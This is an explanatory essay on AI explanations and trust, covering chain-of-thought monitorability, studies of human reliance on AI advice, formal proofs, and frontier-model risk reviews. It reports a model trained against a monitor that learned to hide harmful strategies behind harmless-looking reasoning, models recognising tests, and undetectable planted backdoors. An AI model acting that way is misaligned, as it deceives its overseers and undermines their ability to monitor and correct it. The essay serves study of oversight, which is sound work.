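The decline seems to be a side effect of making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when they have lower perplexity after initial training, meaning they predict text better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link.

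Some changes to a model's design let it do more reasoning without writing it down. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" transformer, which means that it passes its activations through the same layers several times and so can do more steps in sequence before each token. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that, when the model misbehaves, its reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' did. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI reports that experts disagree about whether developers will eventually switch to models that do all their reasoning in activations.

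Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that 13 models usually failed to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as instructions to avoid certain words. According to 凤凰网, recent models in AISI's later tests were better at leaving out specified content, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out without being told to.

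### Training models to write what they use

Training can weaken or strengthen the connection between a model's written reasoning and its answer. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor approved of. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still using harmful strategies.

Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead trained models to increase the mutual information between their reasoning and output (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other). In three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training, this recovered most or all of the performance a monitor had lost. It also helped with models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

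Mutual information doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, though. If the bank's model wrote "her debt is too high" whenever a manager's note led it to refuse someone, a reader could predict refusals perfectly from that sentence without learning their cause. Anwar and Bakker do report that the improvements came with more faithful reasoning.

Even so, people may rely on written reasoning most where it is least dependable. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and found that 217 made claims that depended on the reasoning being faithful. In medical AI, 14 out of 35 did. But a decision with serious consequences can require little computation. The loan network decides Ana's case in three lines of arithmetic, so a large language model could easily decide it without writing anything down. The bank would learn more about the effect of the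 manager's note by deleting it and rerunning the model than by reading the model's reasons.

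## Do explanations help people rely on AI when they should?

Many AI systems advise a person, such as a loan officer or doctor, who makes the final decision. One reason to explain the advice is to help that person judge whether to follow it. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

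Suppose a network recommends approving or refusing each of 100 loan applications and is right on 80 of them. The table gives invented results for a loan officer who sees the recommendations with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (out of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Decisions that match the network's | 72 | 88 |
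| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 |

With explanations, the officer agrees with the network 16 more times, but half of those extra agreements are mistakes, so her accuracy doesn't change. The bank would have got 80 decisions right by following the network every time. To beat that, she has to reject more wrong recommendations than correct ones. If she rejected 10 wrong ones and 4 correct ones, for example, she would get 86 decisions right.

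### DARPA's programme

The best-known attempt to build explanations for this purpose was a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the agency planned the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems. A typical user would be an intelligence analyst who needs to know why a system recommended an activity for investigation.

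The programme's user studies involved about 12,700 people. DARPA reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations could improve performance only if the task was difficult enough for them to help. The preference alone is weak evidence that people relied on the systems when they should have, since the loan officer in the table might also prefer the version with explanations. One of the funded teams, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), concluded that explanations have to be closely tailored to the situation.

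### Showing people the whole model

An unfaithful explanation can mislead people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that, like the bank's scorecard, was a weighted sum. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Both versions made the same predictions in nearly every case, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

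In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to follow the model, which was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected the error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

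Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they told some of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the price more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Seeing them also made no significant difference in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. A bank could try flagging unusual applications and asking officers for their own view before they see the model's.

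### Can a person and an AI do better together?

Earlier studies often found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much better than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often would have improved their accuracy, even if it didn't help them spot its mistakes.

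Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually words that LIME had highlighted.

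On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent. Adding highlights for the AI's answer gave 88 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Adding highlights did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the loan officer's table. On the book reviews, however, people were more accurate with explanations when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

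### Combining the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

Haag (2026) combined studies that compared people who received AI advice with explanations to people who received the advice alone (*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*). Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this would be an improvement of 0.9 percentage points. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest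 risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that used feature attributions, counterfactuals, or examples similar to the case being decided.

A newer meta-analysis is somewhat more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People gained more from AI help in experiments where the AI gave explanations. But those experiments may have differed in other ways, such as their tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. Haag's comparison is better evidence of what explanations add, because both groups had AI advice.

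### Experiments with doctors

Explanations have had mixed results in medicine. In a 2025 paper, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed possible skin cancers both with AI advice alone and with advice plus explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to detecting melanomas and to recognising harmless cases, was 79.9 per cent with advice alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations. The difference was statistically significant, but only 34 doctors did better with explanations, and 20 did worse. Haag excluded experiments like this one, in which the same people tried both kinds of support, because practice with one can affect performance with the other.

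*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with a heat map as well. The increase from adding the heat map was not significant. A wider review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, had no effect in six and made it worse in two.

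Explanations may also help patients and other lay people. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 online workers to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance.

### Why people accept wrong advice

People tend to assume that others are telling the truth unless something makes them suspicious, and Bansal and colleagues think their participants treated the AI similarly. A fluent explanation may give people even less reason to be suspicious. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that clinicians were especially likely to rely too much on AI when they were short of time or when its explanations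 seemed very reassuring.

This is a particular concern with language models, which can write a convincing case for a wrong answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), such explanations made people rely on an AI's predictions more often. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy did not change. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0 per cent of the time working alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also reading its explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation had not made them more accurate.

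Many explanations also show evidence only for the AI's answer. If an AI labels a review "positive" and highlights only the words that support that label, it leaves a complaint at the end unmarked. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they were no more accurate overall, because they also had to work out when it was right to disagree.

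Appropriate reliance can improve without people getting better at spotting mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of input. But there was no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice. If our loan officer accepted 5 per cent more of both kinds of recommendation, she would accept four more correct ones and one more wrong one, so she would make three more correct decisions without getting better at telling them apart.

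### When an explanation makes checking easier

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* cites research suggesting that explanations help mainly when they let people verify the answer. Suppose the bank's network recommends refusing Ana's application. If the explanation is that her debt counted heavily against her, the officer still doesn't know whether refusal is right. But if it is that her application form gives her debt as 0.5 while a credit record in her file gives it as 0.8, the officer can check the file. If the record isn't there, the officer has a good reason to reject the advice.

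This may also be why DARPA found that the task had to be difficult enough for explanations to help. On an easy task, people can check the AI's answer without an explanation. An explanation can help most when the answer is hard to find but the explanation makes it easy to check. The law questions were hard, but so was checking an argument for one of the answers, and very few of Bansal and colleagues' participants said they had used the explanations for checking.

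### Poor tasks or poor explanations?

Some researchers think the design of the experiments makes their results too pessimistic. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only 10 included conditions in which participants found out the correct answer after each case, so most participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger and colleagues also cite an argument that in some experiments even a perfectly rational person could not have worked out the correct answer from the information provided.

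When people received both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to outperform whichever of the two did better alone, by about 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than that baseline by about the same amount. The first estimate comes from only 24 results, and its margin of error includes no benefit. No experiment in the set varied feedback directly, so something else could explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every question, and their explanations still didn't help. Feedback would be hard to provide in lending, since a loan can take years to go bad and a bank never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

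In the apartment experiments, people missed the model's mistakes even though the visible weights were an exact account of it. So the quality of the explanations, which others blame, cannot be the whole problem, although feature attributions can be unfaithful. For some of the reviews, Bansal and colleagues replaced the AI's highlights with phrases a person had chosen as convincing. More participants found these useful, but participants were not significantly more accurate. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should aim to tell people when the AI might be wrong, instead of trying to convince them.

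### Different people need different explanations

These experiments mostly concern people making decisions with AI advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that what works for a manager making a business decision may not suit a regulator or a data scientist.

Developers want to find and fix faults in the model, and they usually have time to investigate. The weights distracted participants in the apartment experiments, but the researchers used them to predict that extra bathrooms would fool the model. Bansal and colleagues mention a readable medical model that had learned that a history of asthma *reduces* the risk of dying from pneumonia. Its explanations led experts to suspect that this pattern was false.

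An expert user, such as a doctor or loan officer, has to decide one case, often quickly. A full explanation of the model could hinder her. The AI's confidence, a warning that the case is unusual, or a piece of evidence she can check is likely to help her more.

Auditors need to know how the system treats many people, and they can't assume that its owner is honest. So they need to be able to run the model on cases they choose themselves.

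The refused applicant needs to know which facts the bank used, so that she can correct any errors, and what change would get her approved. She doesn't decide whether to follow the network's advice, and she would have good reason to want an explanation even if explanations didn't make loan officers more accurate.

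## Can a network that nobody can explain still be trusted?

Explanations have done little to help people tell good AI advice from bad, so a bank that relies on a neural network needs other evidence that the network is usually right. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such evidence can be enough when nobody understands how the network reaches its decisions.

### Relying on a reliable process

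Paul Humphreys, who gave the standard definition of opacity, calls a process *essentially* opaque to a person if that person could never know everything relevant about it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, read this as a claim about justification, on which a process is opaque to people who can't access and check every step of the argument for its result. Someone who knows how an adding circuit works can skip its inner steps and accept its output. But a large computer simulation has far more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. If justified belief in a result required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe a weather forecast based on one.

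Durán and Formanek reject that requirement. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup will probably be good too, which can't be said after a lucky cup from a bad machine. In Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even if they can't follow it.

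Somebody still has to show that it is reliable, and Durán and Formanek describe four kinds of evidence for this:

- Verification and validation. By verification they mean checking that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements.
- Agreement between models built in different ways. In one study, researchers compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people, and the other divided the population into cells on a map.
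- A history of successes and failures.
- Expert knowledge, which is weak evidence on its own because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

These sources must also be reliable. A simulation that needs random numbers, for example, is only as reliable as the program that generates them. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain ends.

Their view is harder to apply to neural networks. They wrote mainly about simulations, many of which start from well-established scientific theories. The loan network isn't based on such a theory, so verification can only confirm that the computer does the arithmetic correctly. Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because networks trained on similar data often share the same faults, which is why attacks on one can work on another. The bank must rely mostly on validation and history, meaning the network's record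 on past cases.

### What a track record covers

Suppose the network made no serious errors in 1,000 test cases. A network that makes such errors 0.3 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making none, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The test is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 0.3 per cent, but not that it is much lower. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the bank would need about 3 million cases without a serious error. A track record can therefore be convincing evidence about common, minor mistakes while providing almost none about rare disasters.

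This calculation assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases. Suppose the network is right about 95 per cent of salaried applicants and 60 per cent of self-employed ones. If a tenth of applicants are self-employed, it is right 91.5 per cent of the time. If half are, it is right only 77.5 per cent of the time, although neither the network nor its accuracy on each group has changed. A bank that recorded the network's accuracy on each group could predict this drop. It would have more trouble predicting the effect of a recession that made salaried people less likely to repay.

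A network's record on ordinary inputs doesn't show how it will perform under attack, because attackers look for the inputs on which it fails. An image network can do very well on ordinary photographs and still misclassify every one that an attacker has altered. A robustness certificate rules out such failures only for inputs close to the certified one. Theorists have also proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that whoever trains a network can sometimes plant a fault that nobody could feasibly find, even with full access to the weights.

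Knowing something about how a network works can show where its past performance will carry over. The classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark would do well on test photographs with that watermark, but anyone who knew about it could predict worse results on other horse photographs. Reliabilism is compatible with this because it allows people to use what they know about a process. Still, reliability and explanation are more closely connected than the theory suggests.

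### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have given lithium to people with bipolar disorder for decades without being sure why it helps. These treatments are justified by evidence from patients that they work.

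London also thinks that explanations can mislead doctors. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. But a large trial found that two of these drugs led to more deaths than a placebo did. Doctors who had insisted on a trial, rather than a plausible mechanism, would have avoided those two drugs.

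The comparison is weaker in two respects. A drug is the same molecule in every hospital, and human bodies change slowly, so a trial's results tend to last. A network may meet different scanners and patients when it moves to another hospital, and its developer may retrain it every few months. After either change, the old results may no longer hold. London allows for some of this, since he wants hospitals to use such systems only for tasks they have been tested on.

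Most drugs also have no opponents that adapt to them. Antibiotics do, because bacteria evolve resistance, so doctors can't assume that an antibiotic that worked well twenty years ago still does. A network that screens loan applications for fraud has a similar problem, and fraudsters can adapt faster than bacteria. London's argument works best for uses like reading scans, where nobody is trying to fool the network and later tests can show whether it was right.

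### Using a readable model instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took the opposite view in a 2019 paper whose title begins *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand from the start. An explanation added afterwards can't match a black box completely, because one that did could replace it. If the explanation matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and the people affected can't tell whether the explanation they were given is wrong.

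Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. Some American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a short list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant:

- is a man aged 18 to 20, or
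- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, or
- has more than three previous offences.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, and it makes mistakes in the data easier to find. A defendant can see at once that someone has recorded four previous offences instead of one, while a typing error among 130 entries could affect a COMPAS score without anyone noticing.

The main difficulty for Rudin's argument is that her best examples use tables of named facts, such as age and number of offences. A photograph contains only pixels, and nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises a tumour or answers questions in English. Rudin and her colleagues have built image networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of stored examples, which makes some of the networks' steps readable, but nothing comparable exists for a frontier language model.

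Readable models can also fail in ways that people miss. The scorecard with 1,000 named entries was easy to attack, and people who could see exactly how a model priced apartments were worse at correcting its error. So a readable model needs a track record too.

London and Rudin disagree less about the bank than one might expect. If a readable model predicts repayment as well as the network does, London's argument gives the bank no reason to prefer the network, and the readable model makes errors easier to find and challenge. The choice is harder when the network is clearly better. If the network finds 900 of every 1,000 cancers and the best readable model finds 850, insisting on readability means missing 50 more. Whether a hospital should accept those extra misses in exchange for a readable model depends on how sure it is that the network will do as well on its own patients as it did in the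 tests.

### Checking the answer

People can rely on a network's answer without trusting the network when the answer comes with something they can check. If a network's output is that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 × 97, anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the network found them or whether it is usually right.

The same approach works for much harder claims if the network writes a formal proof. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from a stated rule of logic. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model can then write nonsense without doing harm, because the checker will reject the proof and the model will have to try again. The checker can be small enough for people to examine thoroughly, even if the model has trillions of weights.

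Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest example so far. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Developers already tested these libraries by "fuzzing", or running them on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing can find a crash but can't show that there are none, because nobody can try every input.

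The project turned these tests into statements to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each statement was that one of 239 test programs would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. These statements have the form of Hoare's claims about programs. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof checker Rocq checked them.

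According to the Russian technology news site OpenNET (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines, which is more than any person could read or needs to. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading data files, let certain inputs write past the end of the memory set aside for them.

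This shifts the need for trust to other things, including the checker and the computer it runs on. An error in either could let a false proof through, but the checker is a conventional program whose rules people wrote and can inspect.

The statement proved may also not be what people wanted. Suppose a bank asks for a program that sorts its customers by name, and requires a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The bank should also have required that the output contain the same names as the input. Likewise, a library that did nothing would never crash. Claude changed the code of some libraries, so somebody has to check that a repaired library still does its job.

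The proofs also rely on a simplified description of the computer. They assume that the program does one thing at a time on one type of processor with a fixed amount of memory, and that Linux behaves as described. EconoTimes notes that the proofs don't rule out other kinds of bugs in the libraries. Anthropic is publishing many of the proofs, along with parts of the system that users have to trust, and has invited others to check them.

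Most decisions can't be checked this way because there is no statement to prove. "Ana deserves a loan" has no exact meaning, unlike "this program never crashes." "Ana will repay" is precise enough, but no proof could settle it when she applies because it is about the future. The bank could still use a small program to check some of the network's decisions against exact rules, such as a legal limit on how much it may lend. In medicine, a biopsy can confirm that a patient has cancer, but doctors use networks partly to decide who needs a biopsy.

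### Judging a frontier model

Developers of frontier language models have to decide whether a model is safe to use when they can explain only a small part of what it does and can't prove that it will behave well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in detail for such a decision. One part covers the risk that the company's models cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

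Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that tests have missed. It also considers severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, given its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones, and its test results. If a model did misbehave, Anthropic expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent much of the harm. This argument is close to what Durán and Formanek recommend, since it combines tests, a history of similar systems and expert judgement.

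METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, examined the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of causing a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the internal version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

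The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. If a model is safe because it has learned to behave well, a more capable model trained the same way might behave well too. But if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, every improvement in its capabilities weakens the case that it is safe. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

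Tests are also less informative if a model can recognise them, which most tested products can't do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company's researchers used interpretability tools to look for signs inside the model that it was treating a situation as a test. They judged that this had influenced something the model chose to do in 43 per cent of the test conversations, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody knows how well the test results predict what the model does in ordinary use. Here too, partial knowledge of a network's insides helps people judge its record.

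Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks the field is not ready for routine audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she notes that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When a model does well on a company's safety tests, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or only taught it to pass the tests.

Outsiders face secrecy as well. In November, METR published two further assessments of the risk that AI could speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's reviewers saw extensive private data,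 but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers of that assessment have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. METR has disagreed with the company, though. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

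### The right to an explanation

A refused applicant may be entitled to an explanation no matter how reliable the network is. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. She asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the European Union's highest court as Case C-203/22.

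The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people in her position to an explanation they can understand and use to challenge the decision. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she can tell which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Giving her an algorithm is not enough, because it would not be a concise or understandable explanation. If the firm claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

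Under this ruling, it would not be enough for the bank to send the refused applicant the three formulas of its loan network. The bank would do better to tell her that it used her income and debt, that debt counts more heavily against people who owe more than they earn, and that she would have got the loan with an income of 0.75. The ruling is harder to satisfy with a large network whose owner can't say how it used the data.

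Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies to people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's credit. They can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

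The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit assessment. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, although that article depends on those rules to determine which systems count as high-risk.
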